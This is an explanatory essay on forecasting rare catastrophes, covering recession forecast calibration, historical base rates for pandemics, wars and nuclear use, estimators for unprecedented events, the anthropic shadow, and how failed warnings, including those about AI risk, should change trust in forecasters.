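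### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing about timing

Economists' recession forecasts are a real example of calibration without resolution. Since 1968 the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked American forecasters for the probability that output will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Lahiri and Wang (2006), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, examined the average answers up to 2004. Output fell in 14% of the quarters in that period (20 in all).

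Forecasts at all five distances passed their statistical tests of calibration. Lahiri and Wang then measured how much the forecasts differed between quarters in which output fell and quarters in which it did not. They also calculated a skill score, the percentage improvement in the Brier score over a constant forecast of 14%.

| Forecast for | Average probability when output fell | Average probability when it did not | Skill score |
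|---|---|---|---|
| **Current quarter** | 56% | 14% | 36% |
| **One quarter ahead** | 38% | 16% | 19% |
| **Two quarters ahead** | 26% | 17% | 5% |
| **Three quarters ahead** | 19% | 17% | 0% |
| **Four quarters ahead** | 18% | 18% | −5% |

A year ahead, forecasters gave the same average probability of a decline whether or not output was going to fall. These forecasts were well calibrated, but they gave little more information than that output sometimes falls. The 20 quarters came from only six downturns, so the calibration tests could not have detected a modest error. The published version, *Evaluating probability forecasts for GDP declines using alternative methodologies* (2013), reaches a more negative conclusion about calibration. It finds that the forecasts have significant skill only up to two quarters ahead, and that even those forecasts lack calibration. These short-range forecasts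 are still the useful ones, because they rise before output falls.

The one-quarter-ahead figure is called the "anxious index". According to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*, it was 32% in February 2001, a month before a recession began. At the end of 2025 it was 24%. Lahiri and Wang found that it averaged 38% before quarters in which output fell and 16% before other quarters.

### The recessions that economists missed

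The count of five recessions foreseen out of 153 comes from An, Jalles and Loungani's *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018). The paper used average private growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, a total of 1,306 yearly cases. A year counted as a recession if output fell, and as forecast to be one if the average growth forecast was negative.

| Date of forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | Success ratio |
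|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **April of the year before** | 5 | 148 | 8 | 3% | 38% |
| **October of the year before** | 14 | 139 | 18 | 9% | 44% |
| **April of the same year** | 84 | 69 | 27 | 55% | 76% |
| **October of the same year** | 118 | 35 | 33 | 77% | 78% |

In April of the year before, the consensus was 88.1% accurate. Someone who never forecast a recession would have scored 88.3%, so the economists, like Finley, did worse than if they had never forecast the event. Finley, however, caught more than half of the tornadoes. The economists correctly forecast five recessions this far ahead, all after the Great Recession of 2008 and 2009 had begun, and had missed all 70 earlier ones.

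Part of this comes from the method. An economist who expects growth of 1% and sees a 30% chance of a recession counts as predicting no recession. Since recessions happen in about 12% of cases, even a well-informed economist should seldom forecast a fall in output a year ahead. But An and colleagues also found that the early forecasts for recession years were very close to those for all years, at around 3% growth, which suggests economists had little idea that the recession years would be different. Output in those years came in almost six percentage points below the forecasts.

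An early forecast of growth carried almost no information. When the consensus predicted growth for the following year, a recession followed in 11.4% of cases, compared with 11.7% overall. The rare forecasts of recession were more informative, since recessions followed 38% of them.

Economists may keep quiet because a false alarm would hurt their reputation more than a hit would help it. An and colleagues consider this possibility but think a lack of information explains at least part of the failure, because forecasters also miss strong booms, which a fear of sounding gloomy would not cause.

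In December 2026, economists are again calm about the risk of recession. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the most common answer to when the next American recession will start was 2029 or later, and that respondents thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause. If they are no better at long-range forecasting than the economists in the earlier studies, that answer is very weak evidence about whether a recession will start in 2028.

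### The recession that did not come

In 2022 American economists predicted a recession, but the economy grew in 2023. A *Wall Street Journal* survey of 66 economists in October 2022 put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 63%, up from 49% in July. The same month, Bloomberg Economics put it at 100%, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). Cowen, in *How Were So Many Economists So Wrong About the Recession?*, cites a poll in which 85% of economists predicted a recession for 2023. The consensus odds stayed at 65% for most of that year, according to Fortune (2023).

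If no recession follows, a forecast of 63% gets a Brier score of 0.40, where lower is better. A forecast of 20%, roughly the yearly frequency of American recessions since the Second World War, would have scored 0.04. One year without a recession doesn't prove the 63% forecast wrong. It would disprove a forecast of 100%, which would get a Brier score of 1 and an infinite penalty on the log score. The repeated forecasts of 65% covered overlapping periods, so they count as one failure.

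The former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers told Axios he had always called recession a significant risk, never a certainty. Claudia Sahm, a former economist at the Federal Reserve, had rejected the idea that a recession was inevitable and said she would take "a victory lap". She deserves credit for that, but one correct call against the consensus is no better evidence of skill than one correct prediction of a crash.

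The surveys also gave higher odds to the recession that did not come than to two that did. The average was 38% in December 2007 and 26% in February 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Economists Say Probability of Recession Within One Year Rises*. Both times a recession was about to begin or had just begun. The economists' average Brier score on those three surveys is 0.44, the same as someone who said 20% each time would have scored. Three memorable cases are a poor sample, because picking surveys by what followed them distorts the comparison. But they are enough to show that a number above 50% from this panel did not mean a recession was more likely than not.

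Axios suggests this is because economic predictions mostly describe the present. At the end of 2022 inflation was above 6% and shares had fallen by nearly 20%. Anyone who took the fall in shares as a sign of recession could have raised another false alarm, like those among Samuelson's nine calls.

### Models that estimate the risk of recession

Statistical models can give a probability of recession that is unaffected by concern for reputation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has built one called Doombot. In mid-2023, its estimate of the risk of a downturn was the greatest and most widespread since the global financial crisis (Chalaux and Turner, 2023). In the United States, at least, no recession followed this alarm either.

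The newest version averages the predictions of many simple equations for each country. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Assess Recession Risks in OECD Countries* (Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon, December 2025) compares its predictions for the next eight quarters with those of four other methods in 20 countries. Every method predicted recessions in the next four quarters much better than in the four after that, the same pattern as in the surveys of economists.

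The main measure in this comparison is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen recession quarter a higher probability of recession than a randomly chosen other quarter, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures how well a model separates the two kinds of quarter, but not how well calibrated its probabilities are. Halving all of a model's probabilities would leave its AUC unchanged, even though none of them could then exceed 50%.

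The choice of cut-off changed the ranking of one rival method, a machine-learning model that pools data from all the countries. The model did well on AUC but rarely gave a probability above 50%. It was among the best methods when Chalaux and colleagues counted any probability above 15% as a forecast of recession, but it came last when they raised the cut-off to 50%.

They also used only the data available at the time of each forecast. For the June 2008 forecasts, later revisions showed output already falling in seven more countries than the original figures did. Using the revised figures would have raised the estimated risk in those countries by 15 to 30 percentage points. A model tested on revised data can therefore seem to have predicted a crisis that it could not have predicted with the data available at the time.

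### Comparing scores on different questions

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) raises several objections to the usual scores. The paper is about testing AI systems, but the objections apply equally to people.

Calibration on its own can penalise useful forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 60% before every event that happens and 40% before every event that does not. The forecaster is poorly calibrated, since events given 60% always happen and those given 40% never do, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every outcome correctly. Someone who always says 50% for the same events is perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, but these forecasts don't help distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. The first forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.25.

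Average Brier scores, however, depend on which questions a forecaster answers. Someone who says 2% for each of a list of disasters that have a 2% chance can expect a score of about 0.02 without any insight. Someone who answers harder questions, where half of the events happen, and correctly sorts them into 80% and 20% chances can expect 0.16, which is eight times worse. On a list that mixes both kinds of question, the hard ones will determine the ranking, and a forecaster could call every disaster impossible with almost no effect on their average score.

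One answer is to score everyone on the same questions. Another is to use a skill score, which compares each forecaster with a simple reference such as the base rate. In this example, the person who always says 2% would have a skill score of zero, and the other would have 36%. But *Forecast verification* notes that the Brier skill score is not strictly proper and is unstable for small sets of forecasts, and that rarer events need larger sets. A single forecaster is unlikely to have enough forecasts of disasters that happen once in several decades.

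Competitions can also reward dishonest forecasts, because a proper score encourages honesty only in people who care about their average score. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election in which each side has an even chance of winning. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question with 0% or 100%, scoring 0 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. The gambler averages 0.5, which is twice as bad, but finishes ahead of every honest forecaster half the time.

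## Estimating the base rate of a rare or unprecedented catastrophe

A forecaster who gives a crisis a 5% chance every January scores well only if 5% is close to the true chance, which forecasters have to estimate from past cases. Their estimate depends on which events they count, how severe an event must be and how far back they look. If there are no past cases, it also depends heavily on their starting assumptions.

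### How often severe pandemics happen

Marani, Katul and colleagues (*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, 2021) estimated a base rate from 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. They measured each epidemic's intensity, the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population at the time.

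An annual probability depends on how intense epidemics tend to be and how many start each year. A single curve fitted the intensities of very different diseases over the whole period, but the yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore estimated today's risk by combining the historical curve with the number of epidemics between 2000 and 2019. The last column below applies the compounding formula to their results.

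| Pandemic at least as intense as | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Average wait (95% range) | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19 as it happened** | 0.33 | 59 years (55–64) | 29% |
| **COVID-19 without countermeasures** | 2.63 | 209 years (182–244) | 9% |
| **The 1918 influenza** | 5.7 | 400 years (332–489) | 5% |

The middle row assumes eight times as many deaths, the highest figure from models of what would have happened in some countries without lockdowns and similar measures. The 1918 influenza was 17 times as intense as COVID-19 but is only about seven times as rare. Because pandemics become less frequent only slowly as the severity threshold rises, a forecaster who has prepared for another COVID-19 has not prepared for the worst that is reasonably likely.

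The ranges in the table are too narrow. Marani and colleagues produced them by randomly changing each figure in the historical data by up to 50%, which allows for errors in the death counts but not for a wrong curve or a change in how often epidemics start. Changes in that frequency have a large effect. By the same method, the average wait for a pandemic like that of 1918 was 91 years when it struck, compared with 400 years now. In a conference summary earlier in 2021, they also estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. Their data include nothing close to that, so the estimate depends entirely on extending the curve.

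Many people had warned of a severe pandemic before COVID-19. Bill Gates said in 2015 that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X", an illness nobody had yet identified, to its list of research priorities. Suppose someone had predicted every January from 2000 that a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 would begin that year. Their chance of being right at least once by the end of 2020 was 30% if such pandemics occur once every 59 years on average, and 10% if they occur once every 209 years.

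The data behind these figures did not include COVID-19, although Marani and colleagues chose the threshold to match it. The historical record implied about 0.4 pandemics of this kind in 21 years, and one happened. That is a reasonable match, but a single pandemic would also fit a rate several times higher or lower. The warnings would have been justified even if no pandemic had followed, because a 1.7% annual chance of millions of deaths is reason enough to prepare.

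### How often large wars happen

The Correlates of War data set, a standard academic source, lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed them in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and restated the results in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

| Battle deaths, at least | Wars in the record | Wait for the next one |
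|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 95 | 1.9 years on average |
| **26,625** | 24 | 7.5 years on average |
| **16.6 million (the Second World War)** | 1 | 161 years on average |
| **1 billion** | 0 | 1,339 years (median) |

The first two waits are simple counts, and the other two come from a curve that Clauset fitted to the larger wars. On this curve, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare, so a small error in the slope makes a large difference to the estimates for the deadliest wars. Moving the slope by one standard error in either direction gives an average wait of between about 125 and 375 years for a war on the scale of the Second World War. The uncertainty is wider still for a war that kills a billion people. *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, a Nautilus interview with Clauset, puts the chance of such a war at 5% within 400 years and 95% within 11,000.

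Historians call the decades since 1945 the "long peace" because large wars have been less common. Of the 24 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, 19 began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset simulated histories in which each war kept its starting year but drew its size at random from the whole record. In 62% of them, some stretch of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars. Clauset concluded that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

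The 62% figure counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years, so it makes the long peace look more ordinary than it was. If 24 large wars fell at random over that time, there would be about a 10% chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years. That is still weak evidence of a change, particularly because people began asking about the period after 1945 only once they had seen how quiet it was.

Other researchers do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and found that the distribution of battle deaths most likely changed in 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for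 breaks without assuming how many there were, and found them around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994.

Researchers disagree partly about what to measure. Clauset counts absolute deaths and objects that dividing by world population nearly always makes war appear to decline, because the population has grown so much. Fagan and colleagues reply that the share of people killed approximates an individual's risk of dying in a war. They found breaks on both measures, but *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no evidence of a decline in raw war sizes. A third measure is how often conflicts begin. According to a book by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), that rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half.

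The dispute changes a forecaster's estimate by roughly a factor of two. The chance of a large war starting in a given year is about 16% at the pre-1940 rate and 8% at the rate since. A forecast of 90% every January is far too high at either rate.

When a war starts, nobody can tell how large it will become. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. In general, a war's deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. Forecasting a major war therefore requires estimating both how likely a war is to begin and how likely it is to grow.

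### Events that have not happened yet

Assigning a 50% chance to any unprecedented event leads to a contradiction when the rule is applied to periods of different lengths. If the chance is 50% in every decade, it is 99.9% over a century, yet the same rule also gives 50% for the century. Wiblin's *Probability and Nuclear War* describes online commenters who thought that a nuclear war in the next 100 years had no meaningful probability, or that its chance must be 50%.

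A quiet record makes high rates implausible. If the annual chance of catastrophe is p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A higher p would make the quiet run even less likely, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound on p. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for records of more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only a risk above about 3%.

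No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945, 81 years ago. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the annual chance is therefore about 3/81, or 3.7%. Two common ways to get a best estimate instead are Laplace's rule of succession and Jeffreys' prior.

| Method | Formula after n quiet years | Chance per year | Chance over the next 100 years |
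|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule of three (upper bound)** | 3/n | 3.7% | 98% |
| **Laplace's rule** | 1/(n + 2) | 1.2% | 55% |
| **Jeffreys' prior** | 0.5/(n + 1) | 0.6% | 33% |

The methods differ in their prior, which is what one believes about the annual chance before looking at the record. Laplace's rule treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, which is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an event and one without. Jeffreys' prior gives more weight to chances near 0% and 100%, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary year with half an event.

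When a record contains many real events, the imaginary ones barely change the estimate. For the 24 large wars in 181 years, Laplace's rule gives an annual probability of 13.7% and Jeffreys' prior gives 13.5%. With no real events, the estimate is the imaginary event divided by the length of the record, so halving the imaginary event halves the estimate.

The years without nuclear war also can't show which of several low rates is right. A run of 81 such years has a 92% chance if the annual risk is 0.1% and a 44% chance if it is 1%, so it favours the lower figure only by about two to one. But it is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%, which would produce such a run about once in 5,000 tries. Someone who has predicted nuclear war within the year every January since 1946 with 90% confidence was wrong about the risk, while someone who gave 1% each time may have been right.

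Forecasters therefore need other knowledge, such as how many states have nuclear weapons and how often they come into conflict. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses how to include such knowledge in the prior. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting from just after Nagasaki leaves out the one year in which a state used nuclear weapons. If 1945 is included, there is one such year in 82 and Laplace's rule gives 2.4% a year, twice the estimate without it. One reason to leave 1945 out is that the United States was then the only country with the bomb and was already fighting a world war.

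Laplace's rule gives a 55% chance of at least one event in the next 100 years. Compounding its 1.2% annual chance as if it were a known constant gives 70%, which is too high because the rule lowers its estimate with every further quiet year. The choice of time unit can also matter. After one quiet year, the rule gives a 33% chance of an event in the next year with time counted in years and 50% with time counted in days. After 81 quiet years, both versions give about 1.2%, so the problem is worst for new risks, which have the shortest records. Sevilla and Erdil describe this problem and propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*.

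*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes more pessimistic when people combine several bounds. Suppose ten disasters have not happened in the past 81 years. The rule gives each an upper bound of 3.7% a year, and these add up to 37%. But applying the rule to the whole list gives an upper bound of only 3.7%, because none of the ten happened in those 81 years.

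### "People have always predicted doom"

A forecaster can also use past predictions, rather than past events, as the reference class. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo dismissed the idea that AI could destroy humanity by saying that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The moderator, the journalist Kevin Roose, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

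Guo's examples are weak. Victorian doctors did speculate that the motion of trains caused madness, but that would not have ended the world. A better version of the argument starts from why people make such predictions. Alarm attracts attention, and some people gain from spreading it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discussed the argument, suggested that most threats don't come true when the people promoting them benefit from being believed.

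If people predict disaster whether or not one is coming, their predictions provide almost no evidence. Suppose 95% of dangerous technologies attract predictions of doom, but so do 90% of harmless ones. A prediction of doom should then raise the odds that a technology is dangerous by only about 6%. Past failures also suggest that such predictions are weak evidence. All 48 of the climate apocalypse predictions whose dates had passed by the end of 2020 had failed. If they were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of such predictions at no more than about 6%. But many concerned the same decades and trends, so they amount to far fewer than 48 separate tests.

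This argument is sound, but it only justifies ignoring the prediction and returning to the event's base rate, not going below it. At the end of 2019, someone who had heard 20 failed yearly predictions of a pandemic could have applied Laplace's rule to them and estimated a 4.5% chance of a pandemic in 2020. The record of past epidemics gave 1.7% for a pandemic like COVID-19. Twenty failures in a row were too few to show that the risk was low.

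The failure of one prediction is also weak evidence about a different danger. The mass famines Paul Ehrlich predicted did not happen, because food production grew faster than he expected, and that has no bearing on viruses or nuclear weapons. His failure is relevant to another forecast only if both make the same mistake, such as extending a trend without allowing for how people will respond. The size of a risk is better estimated from the class of past events than from the class of failed prophecies, which is useful for deciding how far to trust a certain kind of forecaster.

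Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that some prophecies of mass death had come true, including those about the Second World War and AIDS. A reader replied that a sceptical acquaintance would say nobody had predicted these long enough in advance. This is a fair point against long-range forecasters, but if great disasters usually arrive without a long-range prediction, a lack of credible predictions should not reassure us either.

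When accused of raising false alarms, people who warn about AI reply that they have made very few dated forecasts. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and that year's statement on extinction risk, signed by many AI scientists, called for precautions but gave no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known scientists, said in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that nobody could call wrong before 2043. The reply is correct, and it leaves critics with few failed forecasts to count. But it also means that the people giving the warnings have no record of successes, and that they can repeat an undated warning indefinitely.

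Roose's observation about harmless releases is weak evidence. The four quiet years since ChatGPT's release can rule out only an annual risk above about 53%. Each new system is also more capable than the last, so the releases are not repeated trials of the same risk. The closest comparison may be with physicists who warned about nuclear weapons, since in both cases some of the people raising the alarm had helped create the technology, but that class is too small to give a rate.

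When several reference classes are plausible, a forecaster can choose which to use before calculating any rates, then report the range of results. For nuclear war, one class is the 81 years without a nuclear attack, which gives between 0.6% and 1.2% a year. Another is wars on the scale of the Second World War. Clauset estimates an average wait of 161 years for one, or about 0.6% a year. These estimates roughly agree, but they don't confirm each other, because a nuclear war could be far smaller or far larger than the Second World War.

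### When the past stops being a guide

Using a base rate from past events means assuming that the hazard hasn't changed. Marani and colleagues cite research showing that new infectious diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because people were changing the environment and coming into closer contact with animal diseases. If the rate of new diseases tripled, the average wait for a pandemic like that of 1918 would fall from 400 years to 127, and the chance of living through a pandemic like an uncontrolled COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime would rise from 38% to 76%.

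Catastrophes are too rare for us to detect a change in their hazard quickly by counting them. If the annual hazard of an event fell from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of 81 years without one would rise from 44% to 67%, too small a difference to tell the two rates apart. Smaller events of the same kind are more useful because they happen more often. Suppose an average of ten diseases a year pass from animals to people, and a new policy halves that number. Over five years, about 25 diseases would cross instead of 50, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

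Small events are a good guide to large ones only if they still grow into large ones in the same way as before. War is a cautionary example, because Braumoeller found that conflicts had become much more frequent before 1990 but, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?*, found no long-run decline in how deadly they were. A forecaster who claims that a hazard has changed should therefore name the mechanism and say what would look different if the claim were false.

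Clauset told Nautilus that the rules of war must have changed at some point in human history, because if the present pattern had always held, a war with a billion battle deaths should already have happened. But the world's population only reached a billion around 1800, so the lack of such a war before then shows little about how people fought.

Prevention also makes the base rate hard to estimate. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on fixing the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, and few serious failures followed. Many people remember this as a false alarm, and others as a disaster averted. Comparing those who prepared with those who did not would help show which view is right. One Astral Codex Ten reader recalled expecting trouble in the roughly 25% of the economy that had done nothing, and being surprised by how little there was. That would suggest the danger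 was exaggerated, unless the unprepared were protected by other people's work. Another reader suggested that they were, because small firms used standard software that its makers had already fixed. Neither reader had figures to settle the matter.

### Catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them

*Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 per year on the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The bound doesn't apply to dangers that people have created recently. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that it is valid even for natural causes, because no one could observe a record that included human extinction.

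Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the records available to survivors make deadly events look rarer than they are. In their example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a certain period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption and 500 would have one, with people surviving on 50 of those. People would therefore remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

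The factor is larger for more lethal events. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say that historical records deserve no confidence. They apply the argument to hazards that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. Evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as telescope counts of asteroids, avoids the problem. The effect is negligible for recessions, most wars or pandemics like COVID-19, because almost everyone survives them.

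Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 compares a known risk with what survivors would see, whereas people on Earth know what they see and want to infer the risk. For example, suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 50%, and a million calmer ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both kinds, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 periods, there are still people on about 1,400 dangerous planets and 391,000 calm ones.

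Survivors on dangerous planets find, on average, one eruption in their 11 periods, as Ćirković and colleagues say. But only 537 dangerous planets have survivors who find exactly one, compared with about 38,600 calm planets. Someone who finds one eruption is therefore 72 times as likely to live on a calm planet as on a dangerous one, and should conclude that the risk is about 1 in 11, the frequency in the record. The chance of surviving the eruption is the same on both kinds of planet, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Survival is evidence of a low risk, which cancels the bias that the shadow would otherwise cause.

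The anthropic shadow seems convincing partly because of a comparison with fishing. Someone whose net has six-inch holes catches only big fish, so they learn nothing about small ones from the catch. Thomas points out that the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond, while a species' survival depends directly on how often deadly events happen. Thomas also notes that a Martian historian with the same records of Earth would reach the same estimate as we would, even though the Martian could have observed humanity's extinction.

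Thomas expects one step to remain controversial. Some philosophers think that people should reason as if they might have been anyone, so the number of people in each possible world affects the probabilities. Thomas rejects this for ordinary questions about chance, because it would make even the odds of a coin toss depend on how many people would exist after each outcome. Thomas has the better argument on the narrower question of whether to correct a historical frequency upwards, because Ćirković and colleagues calculate what survivors of a known risk would see rather than what they should believe.

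## What failed warnings should do to trust

Some forecasters put the risk of a disaster much higher than the rate at which such disasters usually happen, and many of them have given the same warning before and been wrong. How much a failed warning should lower trust in a forecaster depends mainly on how confident the forecaster was.

### Updating after a quiet trial

Suppose a listener thinks two theories about a danger are equally likely. Under the "2% theory", each trial, such as a year, an election or a dose of a drug, has a 2% chance of ending in disaster. Under the "no-danger theory", the chance is zero. After a quiet trial, the listener should multiply the odds on the 2% theory by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a quiet trial under the 2% theory divided by its probability under the no-danger theory. That is 98% divided by 100%, or 0.98. Three quiet trials multiply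 the odds by 0.98³, or about 0.94, so the 2% theory is still 48.5% likely.

Astral Codex Ten does this calculation for the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine more powerful arms. Sending three new weapons without a nuclear strike is hardly any evidence against the theory that each one carries a 2% risk. It would be strong evidence against a theory that put the risk at 90%, because each weapon sent without a strike would multiply that theory's odds by 0.1. Three would lower its probability from 50% to 0.1%.

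The table shows how likely the listener should think the danger theory is after a run of quiet trials, starting from 50%.

| Claimed risk per trial | After 1 quiet trial | After 3 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% | 40% |
| **10%** | 47% | 42% | 26% | 11% |
| **50%** | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% |
| **90%** | 9% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

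The same method gives the increase in the odds after a disaster. Suppose the listener compares the forecaster who announces a 90% chance of a crisis every January with a rival who always says 5%. A crisis multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% forecaster by 18 (90% divided by 5%), and a quiet year divides them by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%). Two quiet years therefore more than cancel the gain from one crisis, and this forecaster had 19 quiet years. Someone who said 10% every January would have lost little trust over the same 20 years, with even odds against the 5% rival falling only to about 0.7 to 1.

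Failed prophecies, including those from a single forecaster, justify returning to the base rate but not going below it. Alexander imagines a commentator, Penny Panic, who warns before every election that a Republican victory will lead to dictatorship. A listener who thought the chance was 0.00001% hears Penny say 90%, trusts her as much as himself, and settles on 45%. After three elections without a dictatorship, he should be at 0.09%, because he now gives Penny's theory a weight of 0.1%, and it still implies a 90% risk. Further failures should bring him back towards his original 0.00001%.

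Failures can also change how a listener interprets the forecaster's claims on other subjects. If someone's 90% forecasts have come true one time in twenty, their next 90% forecast probably deserves closer to 5% confidence, unless the listener has reason to think they know the new subject better.

### Warnings about a threshold

Alexander also argues in a 2024 essay that some failed warnings are not failed predictions. In the essay's example, a patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks the doctor was never wrong, because the doctor had said only that some dose would be harmful and that the next one might be.

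The argument is easier to check with numbers. Suppose the doctor initially thought there was a 50% chance that the smallest fatal dose was above 1,000 mg, and divided the other 50% as follows.

| Dose | Chance, at the start, that the fatal dose lies between the previous dose and this one | Chance that this dose kills, once the earlier ones have not |
|---|---|---|
| **100 mg** | 2% | 2% |
| **250 mg** | 3% | 3% |
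| **500 mg** | 10% | 11% |
| **1,000 mg** | 35% | 41% |

The doctor's own figures gave an 85% chance that the first three doses would all be harmless, so the three safe doses are almost no evidence against the doctor. The fourth dose is by far the most dangerous. The patient counted each safe dose as an error by the doctor, but the safe doses mostly showed that the fatal dose was higher than 500 mg.

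Alexander limits the argument to dangers that must arrive eventually and grow more likely with each step, as the hazards of ageing do. Increasing the dose of a drug qualifies, because even water is poisonous in a large enough dose, but Penny Panic's election warnings do not. A listener should keep a fixed estimate of the danger she warns about and trust her less each time she is wrong. That trust should fall quickly if she claims a 98% chance and slowly if she claims 2%.

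Alexander also admits making the patient's mistake. Opponents of Joe Biden said that he had dementia in 2020 and 2022, and good public performances seemed to refute them, so Alexander ignored the same claim in 2024. The critics may have deserved to lose credibility, but their earlier claims did not lower the risk, which Alexander puts at about 4% a year for an old man, or 8% over two years.

Some of Alexander's other cases fit less well. For Ukraine, he assumes a constant 2% risk per weapon, although he lists the war among the dangers that rise with each step. Each delivery may have brought Russia closer to a limit, or Russia may have got used to them. If the deliveries were similarly serious, they were more like repeated trials of one risk, and each safe delivery should have lowered the estimated risk of the next.

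The argument applies to AI only where each new system is a larger step than the last. Critics of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, said that people had feared earlier, smaller models that turned out to be harmless. Alexander replied that this is the patient's reasoning, since it would be surprising if AI never became able to do serious harm. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that the next, larger model will be safe because the last one was. It does not excuse anyone who said with 90% confidence that a particular earlier model would cause a disaster, just as it would not excuse a doctor who said that 100 mg would almost certainly kill.

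### When a precaution is worth its cost

Caution has drawbacks that a warning has to justify, so Alexander is wrong to infer that caution is always reasonable from his premise that nobody except perhaps Putin knows where the line is.

Suppose a precaution costs C and avoids a loss of L if the disaster comes. Someone who takes it pays C every time. Someone who doesn't loses L with probability p, or pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, that is, when:

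p > C ÷ L

If salting the roads costs $1,000 and the penalty for letting them freeze unsalted is $5,000, a road manager should salt them whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%.

On the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, Katja Grace applies the rule to the boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as answering a false alarm, the village should tolerate up to 99 false alarms for every wolf. At 99, answering all hundred alarms is as bad as losing the flock once. This assumes that answering a real alarm saves the whole flock. If it saves only half, the limit drops to 49.

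Grace points out that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who sincerely warns of a danger that doesn't happen. Grace argues that fear of this charge has led people to act as if they may give only one warning, when the danger is undeniable, by which time the warning may be too late to help.

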